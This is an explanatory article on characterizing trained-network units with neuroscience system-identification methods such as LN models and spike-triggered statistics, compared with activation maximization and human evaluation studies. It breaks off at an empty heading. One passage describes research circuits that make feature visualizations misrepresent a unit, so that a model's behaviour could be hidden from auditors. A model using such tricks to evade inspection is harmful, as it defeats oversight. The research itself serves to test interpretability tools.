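# Using Neuroscience System Identification to Characterize Units in Trained Neural Networks

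## Describing what a unit responds to

System identification means building a mathematical description of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. Neuroscientists have applied it to single nerve cells since the late 1960s. They present a long run of random stimuli, record when the cell fires, and infer the rule that links the stimuli to the firing. Researchers who study trained neural networks have a similar problem. To understand what an image classifier computes, they have to find out what in the image each of its thousands or millions of internal quantities depends on. One of their main tools, activation maximization, instead searches for the single input that drives a quantity highest, which the researcher then inspects.

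### Units and response functions

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. A typical artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight adjusted during training, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectifier, which replaces negative sums with zero.

A "unit" is any single quantity in the network whose value depends on the input. It can be an artificial neuron, one channel of an image network (a filter that the network applies at every position) read at one position, or a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons' values. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a report on a neuroscience conference, quotes Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic as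 saying that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs.

A unit's activation is its value for a given input, and its response function, f(x), maps each input x to the unit's activation. The counterpart for a neuron in a brain maps each stimulus to a firing rate, the average number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) in a given time.

Anyone with a copy of the network can compute f(x) for any input x, but a table of these values would be too long to understand. An image of 28 by 28 gray pixels, the format of a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 such images, about 10^236. Stimuli in neuroscience raise the same difficulty. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, counts 11,520 dimensions for a color display of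 256 pixels, because each pixel has three colors and the cell's response depends on the last 15 video frames. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2005), in *Features and dimensions*, argue that no reasonable experiment could characterize a neuron whose response was an arbitrary function of even 100 dimensions. Every usable description therefore rests on some assumption about f.

### Reporting the peak or sampling the inputs

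One way to summarize f is to report where it peaks. Activation maximization starts from an input such as random noise and changes it step by step to raise the activation. Chris Olah gives the main argument for this method in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuron that is active for photographs of dogs might depend on the whole head, only an ear, or a background detail that often appears with dogs. If the search builds its image from nothing, whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. Olah cautions that regularization, the extra constraints researchers add to keep the image from turning into noise, also shapes the result.

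The alternative is to draw many inputs from a known distribution, record the response to each, and describe statistically how the response varies with the input. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004) argue for this approach in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, on the ground that knowing a cell is selective for some feature does not necessarily let us predict its response to an arbitrary stimulus. They had in mind experiments with hand-picked bars and gratings, but the same objection applies to an optimized image, because it gives the value of the unit's response function f at only one input.

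Three toy units show how much a peak can leave open. Each takes three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Two of them depend on the weighted sum p = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂:

- The graded unit has activation p when p is positive and zero otherwise.
- The threshold unit has activation 10p − 9 when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it stays silent until p passes 0.9.
- The energy unit has activation x₁² + x₂².

Suppose the search may only use inputs of length 1, so that it cannot raise the activation just by making the input larger.

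| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Graded unit | Threshold unit | Energy unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input in the top row is the peak of both the graded unit and the threshold unit, with an activation of 1 in each. It is also one of the energy unit's peaks, which form a circle, and a search that starts in the right place will return it. Someone who had only these peaks could not tell the three units apart. Repeating the search from many starting points would reveal the energy unit's circle, but it would not distinguish the graded unit from the threshold unit, even though the threshold unit is silent for most inputs that activate the graded unit.

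### The linear-nonlinear model and the relevant subspace

System identification needs an assumption that makes f simple enough to estimate. The most common one is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

f(x) = N(k₁·x, k₂·x, …, k_m·x)

Each k is a filter, a list of weights as long as the input, and k·x is the weighted sum of the input. N is a nonlinear function of those few sums. Chichilnisky uses the simplest case, with a single filter. The graded unit and the threshold unit both fit this case, sharing the filter (0.6, 0.8, 0) and differing only in N. The energy unit needs two filters, for instance (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and its N squares their outputs and adds them. Models of real neurons usually include one more stage, unnecessary for a network unit, that converts the firing rate into randomly timed spikes.

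The filters span the relevant subspace, the small set of input directions on which the response depends. This is a line for the graded and threshold units and the plane of x₁ and x₂ for the energy unit. Changing x₃ has no effect on any of the three units because it lies outside their relevant subspaces. A unit with two or more filters has one relevant subspace, but many sets of filters span it. For example, the pair (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) describes the energy unit as well as the pair given above, because the squared filter outputs again add up to x₁² + x₂². Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck conclude that looking for "the" filters of a cell is meaningless once more than one dimension is relevant.

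The assumption can greatly reduce the number of dimensions. For the fly, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck count at least 50 time points at two or more places on the retina, which gives a stimulus of about 100 dimensions. A classic model of how insects detect motion uses only four weighted sums of those 100 numbers. Once an experimenter has the directions, N depends on only a few variables. With one or two filters, estimating N takes little more than sorting the inputs into bins by their filter outputs and averaging the response in each bin. The amount of data needed to fill the bins grows exponentially with the number of filters, so this approach soon fails as filters are added, and the experimenter also has to assume something about the form of N.

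Another approach restricts the nonlinearity instead of the number of directions. It approximates f by a low-order polynomial whose coefficients are the Wiener kernels. *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) describes the trade-off. A polynomial can approximate any reasonable function, but thresholds and saturating curves, which are common in neurons, need many terms, and the amount of data required grows rapidly with each term. The LN model limits the number of directions but allows N to have nearly any shape.

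In the LN model, the input that most activates a unit is enough to identify its filter if the unit has only one filter and its N keeps rising. Among inputs of a fixed length, that input is the filter itself, scaled to that length. Activation maximization and a successful system identification then produce the same picture, and system identification also gives the shape of N. The two methods give different results for units with several filters, or with an N that rises and then falls.

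### White noise

To find the relevant directions, experimenters usually use white noise, random stimuli whose components are independent of one another, because it favors no direction in advance. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, compare its visual form to the "snow" on a television set tuned to no channel. Independence prevents a pixel that has no influence on a unit from correlating with the unit's activation just because a neighboring pixel has an influence. This can happen with photographs, where neighboring pixels tend to have similar values.

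If each component also follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variance, the distribution of stimuli is spherically symmetric, so every direction is equally common. The experimenter can then compare the stimuli that drew a response with all the stimuli shown. The spike-triggered average (STA) detects a shift in their mean, and the spike-triggered covariance (STC) detects a change in their spread. Under Gaussian noise, the graded unit produces a shift along (0.6, 0.8, 0). The energy unit produces no shift because it responds equally to x and −x, which cancel in the average, so its plane can be identified only from the change in spread.

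The images used to train a network look nothing like noise, so an accurate description of a unit's responses to noise may not describe its responses to photographs well.

### Origins in neuroscience

The mathematical theory goes back to Norbert Wiener's 1958 work on nonlinear systems, and it entered neuroscience through the study of hearing. In *Triggered Correlation* (1968), de Boer and Kuyper showed that an average-response computer, which needs a pulse to start each sweep, can compute the correlation between two signals if one of them supplies the pulses. When the pulses are a neuron's spikes, the machine averages the stimulus that came before each spike. In 1972 Marmarelis and Naka published a white-noise analysis of a chain of neurons, based on Wiener's theory, in *Science*. In a thesis on the catfish retina from the same year, *Nonlinear Dynamic Transfer Functions for Certain Retinal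 Neuronal Systems*, Marmarelis found Wiener's own formulation impractical for a physical system and used cross-correlation instead. In 1976 Bryant and Segundo injected a randomly varying current into neurons and averaged the current that preceded the spikes. In 1988 de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek recorded from motion-sensitive neurons in the fly and computed the covariance of the stimuli before a spike as well as their average. The covariance matrix can supply several stimulus directions instead of the single one given by the average.

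### Three tests of a description

A description of a unit can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to keep three tests apart.

A description can be tested by using it to predict responses to inputs that were not used to build it. Chichilnisky ran this test on ganglion cells, which carry signals from the retina to the brain, in tissue from macaque monkeys. Chichilnisky fitted a one-filter LN model to responses to one noise sequence, then used it to predict the spikes evoked by a different 20-second noise sequence. For one cell, the model's root-mean-square error on the tenth presentation of that sequence was 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond bin. Averaging the cell's own responses to the nine earlier presentations gave nearly the same error, 0.382, so most of the model's error came from the cell's variability. For a second cell, the model could be improved more, since its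 error was 0.499, compared with 0.465 for the average of earlier presentations. Both sequences were the same type of noise, and Chichilnisky leaves open how well such a model describes responses to very different stimuli.

An image from activation maximization cannot be tested this way on its own, because it does not specify how the unit responds to other inputs. A researcher has to add a rule for predicting those responses, for example by using the image as the filter of an LN model.

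**Recovery of directions** means that the description identifies the relevant subspace. For a single filter, Schwartz and colleagues measure the angle between the estimated filter and the true one. If a method returned (1, 0, 0) for the graded unit, the angle would be 53 degrees. With several filters, we have to compare subspaces, because a single vector such as (1, 0, 0) can lie entirely within the energy unit's plane and still span only one of its two dimensions. This test requires knowing the true directions, which an experimenter knows for a simulated neuron but almost never for a real one. Recovering the directions also does not guarantee good predictions. The graded unit and the threshold unit have the same direction, but a person who mistook one for the other would predict badly.

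**Invariance.** A good description also states which changes to the input leave the response unchanged. Some are changes along directions outside the relevant subspace, such as any change to x₃ in the toy units. Others are changes within it, such as moving around the energy unit's circle. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck note that H1, a fly neuron that responds to motion across a wide field of view, responds the same way when the light and dark stripes of the stimulus are swapped. The average stimulus before a spike therefore showed nothing statistically significant, even though the cell was responding to the stimulus. A single preferred image would also have hidden this invariance, because it would have shown only one of the two contrasts.

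### How a network unit differs from a neuron

Neuroscientists developed these methods under constraints that mostly disappear in a network. A neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same stimulus appears, so its response function is an average that the experimenter can only estimate. An ordinary trained network always returns the same activation for the same input, so all the error in a prediction test comes from the description of the unit.

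Recording time is the other main limit in a laboratory. Simoncelli and colleagues point out that an experiment has to end while the cell's properties are still stable, which limits the number of spikes. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes that in a network it is not unusual to record every neuron's responses to millions of images. Researchers can also return later to exactly the same neurons, as can other groups that have the same network. Samples are therefore easier to collect, but statistical error remains. An average over random inputs still varies from one set of inputs to the next, and inputs with more dimensions require more samples for the same accuracy.

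A network also comes with its weights. A first-layer neuron's weights are its filter, so the filter does not need to be estimated. In later layers, the weights apply to the outputs of other neurons, so they do not directly show which patterns of pixels matter. However, the researcher can compute any unit's gradient, which lists how fast the activation changes with each component of the input. No instrument can measure this directly in a living neuron. Activation maximization relies on gradients to improve its image. Gradients are also relevant to system identification because the gradient of an LN unit always lies in its relevant subspace. For example, the graded unit's gradient is (0.6, 0.8, 0) wherever the unit is active and zero wherever it is silent.

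This access makes networks useful for testing the methods themselves. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) observes that neuroscience's common analysis tools shape the whole field, although there is little empirical evidence that they quickly find what researchers are looking for. Lindsay proposes testing them on artificial networks. In a small enough network, a researcher can read the true directions from the weights and compare them with a white-noise estimate.

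## Activation maximization on image classifiers

Activation maximization needs only a unit's activation and its gradient, so it works the same way for a single neuron, a whole channel, or an image classifier's score for the class "dog". Four of the studies below mainly used Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

### The search

The basic procedure has five steps:

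1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Compute the activation f(x) and a penalty R(x), which is large for images with unwanted properties, such as pixels that differ sharply from their neighbors.
3. Compute the gradient of f(x) − λR(x) with respect to every pixel. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, so that x becomes x + η∇[f(x) − λR(x)], where η is the step size.
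5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of steps.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described the version that later studies usually use as their baseline. They ran 2,560 optimization steps per image and mostly maximized a channel's average activation over all positions. For an output class, they maximized the raw score rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

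The result depends on where the search starts. The graded unit of the previous section outputs zero for half of all random inputs, and its gradient there is also zero, so the search has no direction to follow. Maximizing the sum before the rectifier removes this problem. A unit whose activation has several peaks is harder to maximize, since the search usually climbs whichever peak is near its starting point. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, point out that no optimization method can guarantee finding the highest peak of such a function, and they repeated each search from different random images. Their search used no gradients, so that experimenters could also use it on living neurons, and it kept the total energy of the image fixed so that it could not increase the activation just by raising the contrast.

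### What penalties and image priors add

Without any penalty, the search produces an image full of noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier fail. They suspect that part of the cause is the way many networks skip pixels or pool them between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They sort the remedies into three families:

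- **Frequency penalties** punish differences between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They also suppress real edges.
- **Transformation robustness** means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels and rotated it by up to 5 degrees.
- **Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. The results look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second network.

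Olah and colleagues also ran the search on the image's spatial frequencies, scaled to have equal energy, instead of on its pixels. This changes the direction of steepest ascent without changing where the peaks are. The images improved, but the researchers could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different peaks.

A penalty can add something to the image that the unit ignores. Suppose the three inputs of the graded unit are neighboring pixels, and λ is ½. If R is the sum of the squared pixel values, the search returns (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the unit's filter. If R also includes the squared differences between neighbors, the search returns (0.575, 0.55, 0.275), which is 21 degrees from the filter. The third pixel is now bright, although it has no effect on the unit, because a gradual change from the second pixel to the third reduces the penalty.

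In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) interpret the penalized objective in terms of probability. Maximizing f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a density proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about which images are likely, even if the researcher didn't intend it as one. They add that in high dimensions the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. For example, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each of 784 pixels, the most probable image is uniformly gray, while nearly every sample has a length close to 28.

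Optimized images also often produce unusually strong responses. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model of brain responses, a face area's predicted response to an optimized stimulus is about four times its predicted response to a photograph of a face.

### Can people predict activations from the images?

If an optimized image describes a unit well, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of Inception V1. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the same channel. In one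 condition, the reference images were generated by activation maximization and minimization, using the method of Olah and colleagues. In another, they were ImageNet photographs from the two extremes of the channel's activations.

In the first experiment, ten participants judged 45 channels. They were right in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where chance was 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With no reference images, they stayed close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants judged 80 other channels. In the same format as the first experiment, they were right in 72% of trials with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that looked especially interpretable were not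 significantly easier than random ones.

The 82% accuracy shows that the synthetic images carry information about the units. However, the test was deliberately easy, because one photograph came from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom. A participant could pass it without knowing where the unit's threshold lies or how its activation grows. The reference photographs also had an advantage over the synthetic images, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs.

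*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests the case for optimization more fairly, by asking people to separate the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a dog's ear and not to the grass behind it, someone who knows this should choose the copy with the ear still visible.

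The study recruited 323 people online, with 50 participants in each of the main experiment's five conditions. Participants answered about 67% of trials correctly with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with the three alternatives (photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch). Those who saw no reference images still reached 60%. A simple rule that ignores the unit, such as choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible, scored 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the recruits, so inattention does not explain the low scores. The fixed square may be too crude to isolate a small feature, and people did better on trials where the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit. Even so, Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign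 of the special causal information that optimized images are supposed to carry.

In later experiments with human participants, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found no improvement in the interpretability of individual units from larger models, larger datasets, or different architectures and training schemes.

### Networks built to mislead the search

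Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a unit's visualization could be entirely unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. They built a circuit that makes this happen. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is a unit that responds to donuts. They trained a small additional network, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for any image produced during activation maximization. They then combined the three values:

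- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F + kE − k)
- A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During activation maximization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. E can easily distinguish photographs from the images made during activation maximization, because the search starts from noise and never produces images that resemble photographs. E correctly classified 99.49% of held-out images.

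Copying the circuit for every output unit of Inception V1 made it possible to shuffle all the visualizations or replace them with an arbitrary picture such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no detector, added filters that are inactive on natural images but respond to the much stronger activations that optimization reaches. In one layer of ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

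A company could in principle use such circuits to hide a model's behavior from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues think this scenario is rarely plausible and use the circuits mainly to show that a unit's visualization need not reflect its normal behavior. They also looked for a milder form of this problem in an ordinary Inception V1. For ten randomly chosen classes, they compared the activations that class visualizations and photographs produced in each layer. They scaled similarity so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

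In the early and middle layers, activations for a visualization of a cat resembled those for cat photographs about as little as activations for airplane photographs do. This is good evidence that the search puts the network into unusual internal states, but weaker evidence that the picture shows the wrong feature. An image that isolated one cause of a unit's activation would also produce different activations in earlier layers, because it would leave out the background and the other parts of the animal. The comparison also covered only output units, and researchers know what those should respond to.

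### What a peak implies about the rest of the function

The same paper contains a theorem on how much anyone can infer from a unit's extremes. The theorem assumes that every component of the input x, and the activation f(x), lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the search works perfectly and returns the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations. A person or program must use these results, and any general knowledge about the type of function, to predict f(x) for all other inputs.

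If we always guess that a unit's activation is the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, we are never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit and every prediction rule, there is a function with the same visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This holds even if we know that the function is a neural network, piecewise linear, or monotonic (it never falls as its inputs rise, or never rises).

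The proof needs only two functions with the same extremes that differ greatly in between. With a single input x, take

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f₁ is still 0 and f₂ is already 1. The prediction rule receives the same visualization for both functions, so it must make the same prediction, which will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Small networks of rectifiers can compute both functions exactly. The general proof stretches this pair to fit the extremes of any given unit. Since f₁ is 0 from x = 0 to x = 0.5, the argument relies on the search returning x = 0 among many equally low inputs. Tilting the flat parts slightly would remove the ties and leave almost the same gap.

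At x = 0.5 the rule does not determine whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. For convex functions, which curve only upward, the guaranteed error is smaller but still a quarter of the range. A known limit on how steeply f can change helps only if the limit is tight. The extremes determine the whole function if it is constant or a straight line in a single input.

A linear function of two inputs is not on this list. For any b between 0 and 1, the function (1 − b)x₁ + b(1 − x₂) has its minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and its maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but its value at (1, 1) is 1 − b, which can be any number between 0 and 1. This happens because the allowed inputs form a square, and a linear function always has its extremes at the corners. If the allowed inputs all had the same length, the peak would point along the filter, as in the previous section. Geirhos and colleagues accept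 that a suitable penalty could make the linear case predictable.

The theorem is a worst-case result in two ways. It measures the largest error at any input, so a rule can fail by this standard and still be useful on average. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, guessing f(x) = x gives an average error of 0.25 for both f₁ and f₂, compared with 0.375 for always guessing 0.5. The theorem also does not measure how often training produces units that an observer would misjudge. Borowski's participants scored well above chance, which is consistent with the theorem because people's assumptions may happen to suit the units that training produces. The theorem rules out a guarantee for an unknown unit, and Geirhos and colleagues note that the same reasoning extends to a few top-activating photographs.

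They also found some evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. In Inception V1, people interpreted units better when the search path was straighter at the start, although the correlation between the path's angle and the human score was moderate (−0.36).

### Diverse optima and dataset examples

Much of this criticism applies to using a single optimized image. Olah and colleagues recommend optimizing several images for the same unit at once, with a term in the objective that rewards differences between them. For one channel of Inception V1, a single optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so they revised their guess to fur texture. Photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar color and texture. For another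 channel, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars, a mixture that a single image would not have shown. However, rewarding differences can introduce unrelated details.

Dataset examples are the simplest alternative. The researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, ranks them by the unit's activation, and looks at the top of the list. This requires no penalty, and the ranking includes photographs that activate the unit moderately or not at all, which an optimized image cannot show. But the collection may contain no photograph that separates a dog's ear from the rest of the dog. Zhou and colleagues add that if a researcher chooses photographs by an activation cutoff, many will lie just above it, so a small change in the cutoff can change much of the set. Whole photographs can also be uninformative. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*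 (2025) reports that early-layer features in vision transformers often respond to only a few small patches of an image, and shows the most activating patches instead.

Tsai and Cox also explore the inputs around the optimized image. They search at a fixed angle from this peak for the inputs that activate the unit most and least, then repeat the search at larger angles. In the toy units of the previous section, this distinguishes the three units that share a peak. At 18 degrees from the peak, every input gives the graded unit an activation of 0.95 and the threshold unit 0.51, while the energy unit ranges from 0.90 to 1 depending on the direction. Each extra angle requires two more searches, and the results still describe only one neighborhood of the input space.

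Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. The fur example fits that advice, because the optimized images suggested a hypothesis and photographs then tested it. Checking optimized images against photographs is not a complete safeguard, since someone who can alter the network can also manipulate which photographs activate its units most strongly.

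### Feature visualization in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the method to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses one procedure for both transformers and older convolutional networks, including their intermediate layers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies MACO to transformers. MACO, a 2023 method, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the level of a typical photograph and optimizes only how the frequencies line up.

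In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that the older methods did poorly on newer networks. They gave class visualizations back to the network used to generate them and checked whether it assigned the right class. ResNet-50 correctly classified 21% of the images from the method of Olah and colleagues and 29% of those from MACO. The search had raised the target class's score, but it had often raised another class's score more.

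Their own method, VITAL, adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as they do for real reference images, rather than maximizing the activation. For an output class, the references are photographs of that class, and for an inner unit they are patches that activate it strongly. For inner units, VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the target unit, so that grass in the background of many bird photographs does not end up in the visualization of a beak. ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.9% of the images VITAL made for it. For one large vision transformer, a separate model, CLIP, recognized the class in 68% of VITAL's images, compared with 4% for MACO and 65% for real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also found VITAL's images easier to recognize.

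These results show that better priors produce much clearer pictures, even for transformers. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because VITAL copies statistics from images of the class, so we would expect its pictures to look like that class. The ratings for inner units have a similar limitation. Participants rated how well each visualization matched patches that strongly activate the unit, and VITAL uses such patches as its references.

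Zhou and colleagues go further and replace the single best image with a whole distribution. If p(x) is the distribution of natural images, they draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βf(x)),

where a larger β gives more weight to images with high activations. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In practice they use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps, and push each step toward a higher activation.

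Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The features were directions that an auxiliary network had learned to separate overlapping concepts. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average human rating was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO, at similar levels of activation. As in the VITAL study, nobody had to predict the activation for a new image, so the results are not directly comparable with the 82% and 92% reported by Borowski and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that influence the model.

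Sampling from q brings feature visualization closer to system identification. If p is white noise instead of natural images and β is small, the mean of q shifts away from zero in proportion to the average of x weighted by f(x), which has the same direction as the spike-triggered average.

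## Spike-triggered average and covariance on simulated neurons

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of the spike-triggered average (STA) and spike-triggered covariance (STC) comes from simulated neurons and theory.

### The two statistics

Suppose an experimenter shows a neuron random stimuli whose average is zero and records n spikes. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the stimuli that preceded the spikes, with a stimulus listed twice if it drew two spikes. The STA is their mean:

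a = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

The STC is their covariance matrix:

C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − a)(xᵢ − a)ᵀ

For stimuli with d components, C is a d-by-d matrix that records how each pair of components varies together. Its eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the spike-triggering stimuli along that direction. If the experimenter's stimuli have variance 1 in every direction, a direction that the neuron ignores keeps a variance of 1. An eigenvalue well above or below 1 therefore marks a relevant direction. Loosely, according to Simoncelli and colleagues, raised variance suggests that the direction excites the neuron, and lowered variance suggests that it suppresses the neuron.

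For a network unit, the sums run over all inputs, each weighted by the unit's activation: a = Σ f(xᵢ)xᵢ / Σ f(xᵢ). C is weighted the same way. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, suggest this weighting for recordings that use the brightness of a fluorescent dye in place of spikes.

### Why Gaussian noise reveals the relevant subspace

Let the components of x be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. Stein's lemma, an identity from statistics, links the response-weighted average of the inputs to the unit's average gradient:

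E[f(x) x] = E[∇f(x)]

The proof is an integration by parts. The Gaussian density φ(x) is proportional to exp(−|x|²/2), so its slope along the component xᵢ is −xᵢφ(x). This gives

E[f(x) xᵢ] = −∫ f(x) (∂φ/∂xᵢ) dx = ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ) φ(x) dx,

and the last integral is the average slope of f along xᵢ. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck derive the covariance method by applying the identity twice, which yields

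E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)] = E[∇²f(x)].

Here I is the identity matrix and ∇²f is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how f curves.

For a linear-nonlinear (LN) unit with filters k₁, …, k_m, the gradient at any input is a weighted sum of the filters, and the Hessian is a weighted sum of the products kᵢkⱼᵀ. Averaging over inputs changes only the weights. The average gradient therefore lies in the relevant subspace, and so does every eigenvector of the average Hessian with a nonzero eigenvalue. There are at most m of these eigenvectors, whatever the shape of N. Dividing by the mean activation turns the two averages into the STA and the STC:

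a = E[∇f] / E[f] and C = I + E[∇²f] / E[f] − aaᵀ

The toy units from the first section illustrate both formulas. The graded unit's gradient is zero for half of all inputs and averages to (0.3, 0.4, 0), which points along the filter. The energy unit's gradient, (2x₁, 2x₂, 0), averages to zero, so its STA is zero. The unit's Hessian is diag(2, 2, 0) for every input. Since the mean activation is 2, the STC has a variance of 2 along x₁ and x₂ and 1 along x₃.

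The result does not depend on derivatives, which are awkward for a function with corners or jumps. Samengo and Gollisch prove it geometrically, extending an argument by Chichilnisky. They pair each stimulus with its mirror image, which has the same component inside the relevant subspace and the opposite component outside it. Both stimuli have the same length, so they are equally likely, and the neuron responds equally to both. Their components outside the subspace cancel in the average, which leaves the STA inside it. For the covariance, they reflect each stimulus along a single irrelevant direction v and show that each pair's net contribution to Cv points along v. Every irrelevant direction is therefore an eigenvector of C, and all of them share one eigenvalue, which is 1 with Gaussian stimuli. Other stimuli can shift this eigenvalue or create false directions, which becomes a serious problem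 with natural images.

Subtracting the STA before computing the covariance can hide a direction that affects the response. Suppose f(x) = exp(b k·x), with a filter k of length 1. Weighting a standard Gaussian by this exponential moves its mean by b along k and leaves its variance at 1. Samengo and Gollisch cite exponential nonlinearities as a case where the STA reveals the filter but the covariance eigenvalues do not. Without the subtraction, the mean square along k is 1 + b², so the direction stands out. Most researchers use the two statistics together. Schwartz and colleagues first remove each stimulus's component along the STA, then compute the covariance of what is left. Some sharply thresholded and high-order units still barely change either statistic.

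### Activations that can be negative

Firing rates are never negative, but a network unit's activation can be, for example if the researcher reads it before the rectifier or along a direction. Dividing by the sum of the activations may then fail. The linear unit f(x) = k·x has a mean activation of zero, so computing a requires dividing by a number close to zero.

The remedy is to leave out the division and average f(xᵢ)xᵢ and f(xᵢ)(xᵢxᵢᵀ − I). Stein's lemma does not require f to be positive, so these averages still estimate the mean gradient and the mean Hessian. Irrelevant directions now have eigenvalues near 0 instead of 1, and the sign of a nonzero eigenvalue shows whether f curves upward or downward on average along its eigenvector.

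Subtracting the mean activation from every f(xᵢ) first also helps. A constant added to f doesn't change either expectation, because x averages to zero and xxᵀ averages to I, but it adds noise in a finite sample. For the graded unit, subtracting the mean reduces the expected error in the filter's angle by about 17%. Another option is to split the activation into max(0, f) and max(0, −f), which depend on the same filters as f, and analyze each part like a firing rate.

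Simoncelli and colleagues simulated a neuron with a single filter and a realistic spike generator, in which each spike influences the timing of the next. The STA was a biased estimate of the filter, and the STC showed additional suppressive directions that came from the spike generator. Ordinary feedforward units don't have this problem because their activations depend only on the current input.

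### Three model neurons

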